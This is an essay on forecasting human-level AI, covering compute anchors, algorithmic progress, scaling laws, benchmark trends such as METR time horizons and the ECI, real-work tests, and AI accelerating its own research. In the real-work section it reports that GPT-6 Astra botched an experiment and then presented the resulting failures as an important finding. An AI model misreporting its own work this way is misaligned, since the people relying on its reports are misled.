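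His ranking has an advantage over a single anchor because it can fail at many points. For example, a bee outranking a cat would have counted against it. But it is a loose test, because ranking the animals by the number of connections in their brains would give the same order, and ranking the machines by date would give nearly the right one. Comparing animals with machines is harder still. GPT-3 outranks a raven by a factor of 15, yet it couldn't fly, find food or use a tool.

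The largest known training runs now use tens of times as much compute as Cannell's total for a human. He had allowed for some delay because he expected researchers to need new algorithms as well as scale. But he thought a lack of ideas rarely limited progress, since testing ideas takes far more resources than coming up with them.

### How fast software improves

Researchers combine hardware and software progress in a single measure, effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP using methods three times as efficient as last year's, the run's effective compute is 3 × 10^26 FLOP relative to last year's methods.

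In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano used chess to separate the contributions of hardware and software. He compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer championship, with a modern program. With modern software, a team could have won that championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget. With modern hardware, it could have won on less than a thousandth. Hardware therefore mattered more for reaching the 1995 standard, but software seemed far more important for reaching the 2015 standard, because the old programs could hardly reach it on any amount of hardware.

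Several recent estimates of algorithmic progress in language models are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three, including Epoch AI's finding that the training compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, and Amodei's guess that efficiency was improving fourfold a year, which means halving every six months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reached a similar figure using prices. It found that the price of running a model at a given benchmark score had fallen five- to tenfold a year. The researchers then looked only at freely available models, to exclude the effects of competition, and subtracted the fall in hardware prices. They attributed the remaining gain, about threefold a year, to algorithms.

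Other estimates are much higher. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* finds that most measurements of software progress fall between 2.5-fold and 3.5-fold a year, but its author guesses 6.3-fold when more kinds of improvement are included. Training compute was growing 4.5-fold a year at the same time, so by that guess software would account for about 55 percent of progress.

The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each level of ability, it tracked the least training compute any model had needed to reach that level. On a weighted average, this minimum fell 60-fold a year, or by half every two months. A commenter on the LessWrong version thought 60-fold was too high and threefold too low.

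Matching an existing model is easier than being first to reach its level of ability, because a developer can train a smaller model on that model's answers with very little compute. Developers can't copy a human-level AI before one exists, so how quickly they match existing models is a poor guide to when the first one will arrive.

Even the lower estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that different statistical assumptions could change some of them by almost a factor of ten. Better training data may also have contributed more than better algorithms. If so, part of the progress depends on a continuing supply of good data.

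A further complication is that the value of an algorithm can depend on how much compute a developer has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares modern methods with LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads text one word at a time. In small experiments, at about 10^15 FLOP, all the improvements together saved a factor of only 7.9. The researchers then extended the trends they had measured to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a scale typical of 2023:

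- Replacing LSTMs with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved a factor of 352.
- Dividing compute better between larger models and more data saved a factor of 3.7.
- All the other improvements saved a factor of 2.6.

These multiply to about 3,400, and the paper gives 3,360. The Transformer accounts for 72 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The larger-scale figures are extrapolations, but they support Yudkowsky's suspicion that old methods would need much more than twice the compute.

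They also support Moravec's side of his argument with McCarthy. With the computers of the 1970s, or even those of 2010, a researcher would have had little reason to prefer the Transformer. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a review that similarly found that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and confirm. If compute stops growing, software progress may therefore slow too.

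### Cotra's forecast from late 2026

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander examined what had gone wrong with Cotra's forecast, six years after it was made. He drew on John Crox's comparison of the assumptions in two models with Epoch AI's data. The models were Cotra's original and a 2023 version by Tom Davidson, who added the effect of AI speeding up research.

Cotra and Davidson were fairly accurate about spending and hardware prices. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they expected to be about 1.3-fold a year but was about threefold. They expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold, because physical training compute alone grew about 3.6-fold and better algorithms multiplied that by about three. Over five years, the expected rate would increase effective compute by a factor of about 600, and the actual rate by about 140,000.

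Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to two or three years because she expected slower progress on a broad goal than on a narrow benchmark. According to Alexander, later research found that algorithms improve faster on difficult tasks, where researchers have more left to discover. Cotra had acknowledged spending less time on this input than on any other.

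She had also assumed limits on how much algorithms could ever improve. For the short-horizon anchor, the limit was about a hundredfold by 2100. If algorithms improved threefold a year, developers would have passed that limit in 2024.

Davidson's model gave a date of 2030 when Crox used Epoch AI's figures as inputs. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports the results of running Cotra's model with predictions that experienced forecasters made in 2022. They expected slower progress in hardware, spending and algorithms, and the model gave a median of about 2090. Cotra's training requirements can therefore give dates about sixty years apart, depending mostly on growth rates that people can check within a few years.

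The next table shows when effective compute would reach each of Cotra's medians. It starts from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and multiplies by 10.7 each year, which gives the equivalent of 4.5 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods by mid-2026. The last column assumes that training runs then stop growing while software keeps improving threefold a year.

| Anchor | Growth continues at 10.7-fold | Only software improves |
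|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Passed in 2024 | Passed in 2024 |
| Short horizon | 2027 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2030 | 2034 |
| Medium horizon | 2031 | 2036 |
| Long horizon | 2034 | 2044 |
| Evolution | 2037 | 2050 |

The dates in the first column are probably too early for the later anchors, because electricity and money will limit the growth of training runs. So far, though, spending has grown much faster than the 1.4-fold a year that Cotra assumed for the years after 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though that pays for much more than one training run. The dates in the second column may also be too early, because software progress seems to depend partly on growing compute.

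Effective compute passed the median estimate of Cotra's lifetime anchor in about 2024, but AI has not yet transformed the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. This is evidence against the low end of Cotra's range. Effective compute will soon reach the short-horizon anchor's median too, which will test that estimate in the same way.

### Whether a new algorithm would be a leap

A major new algorithm could bring human-level AI sooner than any of these dates, yet it might not count as a discontinuity under AI Impacts' definition, which requires a substantial jump to equal at least ten years of earlier progress. If software efficiency triples each year, the Transformer's 352-fold gain equals a little over five years of progress. If algorithms had been halving the compute needed only every two and a half years, as in Cotra's forecast, the same gain would equal 21 years and would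 qualify.

The Transformer's advantage was small in small models and grew as developers trained larger ones, so they did not gain the factor of 352 all at once. A graph of effective compute would show a steeper slope after 2017 but no sudden step, much like the changes in growth rate that Grace found in many older technologies.

Alexander sees only two clear accelerations in modern AI. Training runs began to grow faster around 2010, and the length of tasks that models could complete began to rise faster around 2024, after developers let them reason for longer before answering. He does not think the second was the kind of upheaval that Yudkowsky had predicted.

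The definition becomes less useful when progress is this fast. At threefold a year, a hundred-year jump would require an algorithm about 10^47 times as efficient as its predecessor. Such an algorithm would reduce even the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP to less than one operation, so no real algorithm could qualify.

A much smaller advance could still let developers start training transformative AI right away. In the table above, effective compute in mid-2026 is about 67,000 times too small for the medium-horizon anchor. An algorithm that closed this gap overnight would provide less than five years of progress at the recent rate, so AI Impacts would not class it as even a substantial discontinuity.

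## Whether AI abilities have risen smoothly with compute

Effective compute measures what developers put into an AI system. To predict human-level AI from it, forecasters also need to know how much ability a given amount produces, and whether ability grows steadily or in leaps as effective compute increases.

### Prediction error falls smoothly

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Its prediction error, or loss, is high when it gives little probability to the token that comes next. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of widely varying sizes. When they divided compute well between larger models and more data, the loss was proportional to C^-0.05, where C is the training compute. Some of their trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

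Under this rule, each doubling of compute cuts the loss by the same proportion, 3.4 percent. Halving the loss takes 20 doublings, or about a million times as much compute. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind fitted a more detailed formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

loss = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Only the other two terms shrink as compute grows.

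Curves like these make good forecasts. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its training compute. But a low loss is useful only for what it lets a model do, and a forecaster who knows that the next model's loss will be 3.4 percent lower still doesn't know whether the model will be able to add three-digit numbers.

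### The dispute over emergent abilities

Some abilities seemed to arrive suddenly as models grew. Wei and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, which calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. On a test of short sums, OpenAI's GPT-3 models got almost nothing right until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better.

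This made it hard to forecast abilities from compute. A researcher who tested only the smaller models would have seen a flat line and no sign that larger models would do better.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the apparent leaps in ability came from how researchers scored the tests. An arithmetic test usually gives no credit unless every digit is right. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size. When they asked many more questions, they found that even the small models got a few right. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92 percent of the apparent leaps occurred under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. Schaeffer's team also made image-recognition networks appear to leap by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

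Wei and colleagues had already noted that strict scoring might hide gradual improvement. Later work found that scoring explains much of the apparent suddenness, but not all of it. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models of different sizes at the same loss. On some tests, the models stayed at chance level until their loss fell below about 2.2, even when the score gave partial credit.

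Other researchers tried to predict the leaps. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) placed dozens of public models on a common scale of ability. Many supposedly emergent abilities followed an S-shaped curve on this scale, and results from weaker models were enough to predict the performance of stronger ones. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a single task, which made the leap appear in weaker models than usual. They could then predict the leap in models trained with up to four times as much compute. At the recent growth rate of training runs, a fourfold increase takes about a year.

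### A task with fifty steps

Much of the dispute arises because some people test single steps and others test whole tasks. Suppose a task has 50 steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of finishing is p^50, which is 0.5 percent at p = 0.90 and 61 percent at p = 0.99. The same improvement therefore takes a system from good to very good on single steps and from useless to useful on the whole task.

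The table shows what happens each time the error rate per step halves. The last column gives the task length at which the system would succeed half the time.

| Errors per step | Success on a 50-step task | Steps at which success is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 5% | 8% | 14 |
| 2.5% | 28% | 27 |
| 1.25% | 53% | 55 |
| 0.625% | 73% | 111 |

The same improvement looks like a leap in the middle column and steady doubling in the last one. So the length of task a system can manage should grow more smoothly than its score on any particular long task.

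In real work, unlike in this model, people and AI agents can often notice and fix mistakes, and some steps are much harder than others.

### METR's time horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do most of the tasks, and takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. Each AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

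This length is the agent's 50 percent time horizon. It measures how hard a task the agent can do, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

METR (2026) found that the longest horizon doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. Since 2023 it has doubled every 131 days, which is about sevenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons* puts the latest rate at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for succeeding. Developers could increase the compute used for reinforcement learning very quickly while it was small, but they can't keep doing so once it makes up much of their total compute.

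Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the group's figures for recent models, as they stood in October 2026:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% range) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |

Opus 4.6 is not clear evidence of a jump. It doubled GPT-5.2's horizon in eight weeks, and on the trend since 2023 that should have taken about 19, so it is only eleven weeks ahead. The error ranges of the two models overlap, and the range for Opus 4.6 alone covers 3.5 doublings, or about 15 months of progress. Its 80 percent horizon, the length of task it finishes four times out of five, was hardly longer than GPT-5.2's.

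If every step carried the same risk of failure, as the simple model of equal steps assumes, the 80 percent horizon would be about a third of the 50 percent horizon, or nearly four hours for Opus 4.6. The measured figure is 70 minutes. Agents fail at short tasks more often than the model implies, probably because some of those tasks need a skill the agents lack. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

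The time horizon has therefore shown a fairly steady exponential trend that became steeper around 2024, with no clear jump. It can't show what happened after the spring of 2026. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. Of its 31 tasks that take a person at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five and had estimated the others. When Metavert checked in October, it found no later update.

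METR's tasks also differ from most paid work. They have clear goals that a computer can check, and they require no knowledge of a particular company or project. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Agents do worse when the work is messier, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

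A single set of tasks eventually becomes too easy. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many benchmarks. Epoch AI assumes that each model has one level of general ability, and that each benchmark has a level of difficulty and a steepness, which determines how fast scores rise with ability. It estimates all these numbers together. Some models have been tested on both older and newer benchmarks, so the scale can continue after the older ones become too easy.

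Epoch AI set the index's arbitrary scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon.

The table combines Epoch AI's figures up to June 2026 with the two later records in Epoch AI's November newsletter.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 121–130 |
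| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 | 133–138 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 159 | 156–161 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 159–166 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | |

The best score rose by about 6 points a year among ordinary language models and by about 14 a year among reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024.

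Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether this was a real change. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results on four measures of ability and checked how well each predicted the later ones. On the ECI, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale) and an index of mathematics tests, the best forecast came from two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

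The ECI thus shows both a small jump and a large change of slope. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024, and progress at the earlier rate of six points a year would have raised that to about 131 by September. The o1-mini model scored about five points above that projection, a jump equal to about ten months of earlier progress, whereas AI Impacts would require ten years.

The change in slope mattered much more. A forecaster in June 2024 who assumed growth of six points a year would have expected the index to reach 174 in late 2031, but it did so five years earlier, in November 2026. Grace's count of growth-rate changes in older technologies also suggested that such a change could make a forecast wrong.

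Researchers can't date the change precisely. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the best fit had the pace rising from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. The same researchers found that progress on METR's measure accelerated by 40 percent in October 2024.

Neither measure is plotted against compute, and the change of slope shows why neither should be read as if it were. Developers had been making training runs several times larger each year since long before 2024. According to Epoch AI, the main change around then was in how they used compute. They used more of it for reinforcement learning and let models reason for longer before answering. Each doubling of training compute then produced a larger gain in ability. The scaling laws of 2020 could not have predicted this, because they describe only how well a model predicts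 text.

The acceleration may also be narrower than it looks. The measures that sped up mostly test mathematics and programming, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers. Abilities that are harder to check may not have improved as fast.

Claude Fable 5.2's score could be the start of another change. Fable 5 scored 162 in June, so at 14 points a year the record would have been about 168 in November. Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is about five months ahead of that pace. Epoch AI notes that people have been discussing whether AI now speeds up AI research, but calls the score just one data point.

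A five-month lead is also close to the smallest lead the index can detect. The 90 percent range for Fable 5 is more than six points wide. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) originally gave Astra a score of 166, three points below its score in November. Scores can shift when Epoch AI adds benchmarks or changes its method, as it did that month. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents the new method as a better way to estimate uncertainty and compare models. By that method, Astra has a 99 percent chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1 but only a 72 percent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

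Perfect scores are also a problem, because a score of 100 percent implies infinite ability in a model of this kind. The researchers therefore have to treat it as slightly lower, and Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on how they do this. The problem grows as more AI models get everything right.

### Two sudden rises in 2026

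ARC-AGI-3 places an AI system in small, unfamiliar games and leaves it to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve all the games and the best AI models scored under 1 percent. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9 percent.

Part of that rise came from a change in the test conditions. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI applications, points out that Astra used an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps. The older models on OpenAI's chart had no such adapter. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models but 70.3 percent with the standard one, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup that month.

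Even on the standard setup, scores rose from almost nothing to more than 70 percent in eight months. The years-of-progress definition can't measure this jump sensibly. A 70-point gain would equal 140 years of progress if models had been gaining half a percentage point a year before March, and an infinite number of years if they had been gaining nothing. The jump also can't count as robust, because a test on which every model started near zero has no established trend.

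A smooth rise in general ability can produce a curve like this on a single test. Suppose a model at 159 ECI points, the level of GPT-5.4 Pro in March, scores 1 percent, and each additional point multiplies a model's odds of solving a game by about 1.5. Models at 164, 169 and 174 would then score 7, 34 and 79 percent. This is only an illustration, since a curve with two adjustable numbers can always pass through two points. But Epoch AI fits curves of the same shape to real benchmarks, and some are steep enough that a small gain in general ability raises the score a lot.

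Scores also rose quickly on the previous version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, where OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent in May 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54 percent in December. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose somewhat faster, but such a rise was no longer new. MindStudio reports that the ARC Prize team described Astra's result as a real step change in interactive reasoning while cautioning that it did not prove general intelligence.

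On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best model scored about 5 percent when the tier launched in July 2025. Gemini 3 Pro reached 19 percent in November 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro 31 percent in January 2026 and GPT-5.5 Pro about 40 percent in April. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, according to the AI newsletter Latent Space.

1. From July 2025 to April 2026, the record rose by 35 points in a little over nine months, or about 3.7 points a month.
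2. At that rate, it would have reached about 56 percent in early September.
3. The actual score was 41 points higher, which equals about 11 months of earlier progress.

Odds suit a score that can't exceed 100, and using them instead of percentage points gives almost the same answer. The revision may account for some of the gap, but even without allowing for that, the jump is less than a tenth of the size AI Impacts calls substantial.

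No gain on this test could have been that large, because ten years of progress at 3.7 points a month is 444 points and the scale ends at 100. The definition suits measures without a ceiling, such as the height of buildings, but no gain on a percentage test that improves this fast can ever meet it. To a mathematician, a system that went from solving two in five problems to nearly all of them within five months had plainly changed suddenly.

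A third case is what models can do without writing out their reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT). *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found signs that this ability had begun to grow significantly faster with Astra. Its estimate of Astra's time horizon is a rough guess, because the researchers had too few long tasks to measure it well.

### Work that has to be finished

A benchmark score rises with every additional correct answer, while an employer usually needs work that is good enough to use. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI models on work that Epoch AI's staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. They graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average.

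They still count 65 percent as a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces. The remaining 35 percent may also contain the harder requirements. In one trial, Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set the models' text limit so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to read, even after seeing many examples of Epoch AI's graphics.

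In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores. None met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models matched an outside contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although their ECI scores are about the same. Models with similar scores on a general index can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are for a particular kind of work.

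Other tests that require complete success give similarly low results. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, in which models handle projects that would last several weeks, using thousands of emails, messages and other files. Claude Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3 percent of the tasks.

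The fifty-step arithmetic shows how quickly such results could change. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports results on GDP.pdf, a test with questions about 100 professional documents, graded on 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per document. GPT-6 Astra's answers met all their criteria 33.2 percent of the time. If each document has one question and the criteria are independent, a model that meets each criterion 92 percent of the time would get about that score. At 99 percent, the share of perfect answers would rise from a third to almost nine-tenths.

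The criteria are unlikely to be fully independent. A model that misreads a document will fail several at once, so the true curve is probably less steep. The last few errors may also be the hardest to remove. Still, a low rate of finished work is weak evidence that models are far from being able to do the work. For example, the Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts those a client would accept. The best agent completed only 2.5 percent in the original results, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* has since reported that the newest models complete substantially more.

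### What an average can hide

An average over many tasks can rise smoothly even when performance on each task changes suddenly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to language models. It proposes that a model learns many separate skills abruptly, the common ones first and the rare ones later, and that together they produce the smooth fall in loss that Kaplan and colleagues had measured. The GPT-5 agent that always succeeded at a third of its tasks and always failed at another third is consistent with this theory.

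Something similar has happened at Epoch AI. Hong and colleagues removed basic chart-making from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and staff now hand part of that job to AI. For whoever used to make the charts, the change came when one model crossed a threshold, but chart-making is only one small task among the many that make up the organisation's output.

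The effect on the economy will be gradual, as Christiano expects, if tasks cross their thresholds at different times. But many tasks could cross at about the same time if they depend on the same skill that models lack. Hong and colleagues found that models did well on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and badly on work that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Planning, research and design all require these skills, so a model that overcame the weakness could become acceptable at many jobs at once, even if its ECI score was only a few points higher than its predecessor's.

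Partial scores make such a change easier to see coming. If a model improves from meeting 65 percent of a client's requirements to meeting 82 percent, a client who only accepts or rejects finished work will reject it both times and miss the improvement. Grading each requirement separately shows the improvement and which requirements are still unmet. Snell's method gives researchers similar warning about single abilities, but only about a year of compute growth ahead. Nobody has shown that either kind of measurement can be used to predict when a model will meet the last requirement.

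## What changes when AI speeds up its own development

Counting doublings gives a date only if forecasters know how long each doubling will take. Shortages of money and electricity could lengthen the doublings, while AI could shorten them by doing part of the research that improves AI. Each better system would help its developers build the next one faster than the last. AI could then pass through every intermediate level of ability and still cover the last stretch to human level within months.

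### How the feedback works

The simplest model of this loop depends on one number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much ability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Cumulative research effort is all the research done so far.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Whenever software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research per month. But improvements also get harder to find:

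1. To double efficiency, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before.
3. The AI now does that research twice as fast.
4. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

If r is 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same amount of time. At r = 1.4, each doubling takes 0.82 times as long as the last, and at r = 0.7, it takes 1.35 times as long. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

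| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 7.2 years | 27 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.4 | 4.9 months | 1 month | 2.4 years |

At r = 1.4, each doubling comes so much sooner than the last that any number of doublings would fit into less than three years. Software can't improve forever, so r must eventually fall below 1, and the loop then slows down. The loop is also weaker while people still do much of the research, because the number of human researchers doesn't double when software does.

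### Estimating r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the number of times efficiency doubled over some past period by the number of times cumulative effort doubled over the same period, so r is above 1 only if efficiency grew faster than cumulative effort. If algorithms for language models improve threefold a year, efficiency doubles about 1.6 times a year. That gives an r of 1.4 if cumulative effort grew 2.2-fold a year, but only 0.7 if it grew 4.8-fold.

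Effort is the harder of the two to measure. Researchers can measure it by headcount, wages or the compute used in experiments, and these have grown at different rates. Some of the best data come from image recognition, where Epoch AI estimated r at about 1.4. The estimate for the chess program Stockfish was about 0.8. In 2025, Tom Davidson, who had extended Cotra's model, and Tom Houlden used a middle value of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the one before, and at the top it takes 0.6 times as long.

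Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, conclude that the feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of finding improvements. The data don't support a much stronger claim, because the estimates fall on both sides of 1 and all come from periods when people did the research and the supply of chips was growing.

### Davidson's models

In Davidson's 2023 extension, known as the compute-centric model, AI contributes to progress before it reaches human level. As AI learns to do more tasks, it adds to the labour that improves algorithms and chips, and it attracts more investment. Davidson measured takeoff from when AI can do 20 percent of jobs, by economic value, to when it can do all of them. His median estimate was about three years. AI systems that can do 40, 60 and 80 percent of jobs all appear along the way, so takeoff in this model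 is gradual but also very fast.

Davidson and Houlden later considered what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing and AI sped up its own development through software alone. They gave a roughly 60 percent chance that this would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit more than ten years of progress into that time.

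Besides the software loop, *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) considers AI that designs better chips and AI that runs the whole process of making them. These loops might start more gradually but could also become very fast, and they remain possible even if the software loop never starts or soon stops. A software loop would probably concentrate power in one company or country, while a loop that included manufacturing would involve many countries and industries.

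### What could hold the loop back

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, suggests that the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the chips used for experiments. By this formula, ten times as much labour on the same chips makes software progress only about 3.5 times as fast.

A limit on experiments can change the outcome of the basic model. Suppose r is 1.4 and better software doubles the amount of research labour but not the number of experiments. Each doubling of software performance then makes research 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast, instead of twice as fast. The next doubling needs 1.64 times as much research, so it takes 1.12 times as long as the last one, and progress slows down even though r is above 1.

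The formula may overstate the speedup, because it lets labour replace chips without limit. Under the formula, a thousandfold increase in labour would make progress about 45 times as fast. But if every important idea needs a large test, most of those extra researchers would be waiting for chips. The Transformer's advantage was small in small models, so at least some important ideas seem to need large tests.

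However, more efficient software can also reduce the compute each experiment needs, and better researchers choose more informative experiments. Forecasters call the skill of choosing them research taste, and AI may be acquiring it quickly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) cited preliminary results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste. The test used only tasks with verifiable answers, so it may have left out the hardest choices.

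Tasks that AI can't do could also limit how much it speeds up research. If AI does 90 percent of a research job instantly and the other 10 percent takes as long as before, the job gets done ten times as fast. To make it a hundred times as fast, AI would also have to do nine-tenths of the remaining work instantly. A developer could therefore automate most of its research and see only a moderate speed-up, then see a much larger one when AI takes over the last few tasks.

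Training is another source of delay. Developers can discover a better algorithm in a week, but training a new system from scratch takes months. Very fast takeoffs became less likely in the AI Futures Project's model when the group, which includes Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, added this delay. Developers can avoid part of the delay by using efficiency gains to shorten training instead of making the next model larger. Eth and Davidson find possible ways around both the training time and the computing power needed for experiments.

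### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The highest estimates of how much AI speeds up research come from asking staff. In a September 2025 survey of heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, the median respondent said AI made coding 1.25 times as fast. By spring 2026, the average answer in another survey was four times. The surveys covered different groups and used different kinds of average, so the increase between them is uncertain.

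Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that if a fourfold speed-up applied to all of the employees' work, Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI or to give it up and have every technical employee do four hours of work every hour. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that the company's AI was that useful.

People are also bad at judging their own speed. In an early-2025 trial by METR, programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but the tools had slowed them down by about 20 percent. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a report on the risks of automated research. It said that too few people had taken part, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

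Counting code is one way to measure the speedup without relying on people's opinions. Anthropic reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and nothing else got faster, a standard economic formula gives a 2.8-fold increase in research output (the square root of eight). This estimate may be too high, because AI tends to write longer programs than people do, and staff may now write programs that weren't worth writing before.

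The most thorough investigation is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times.

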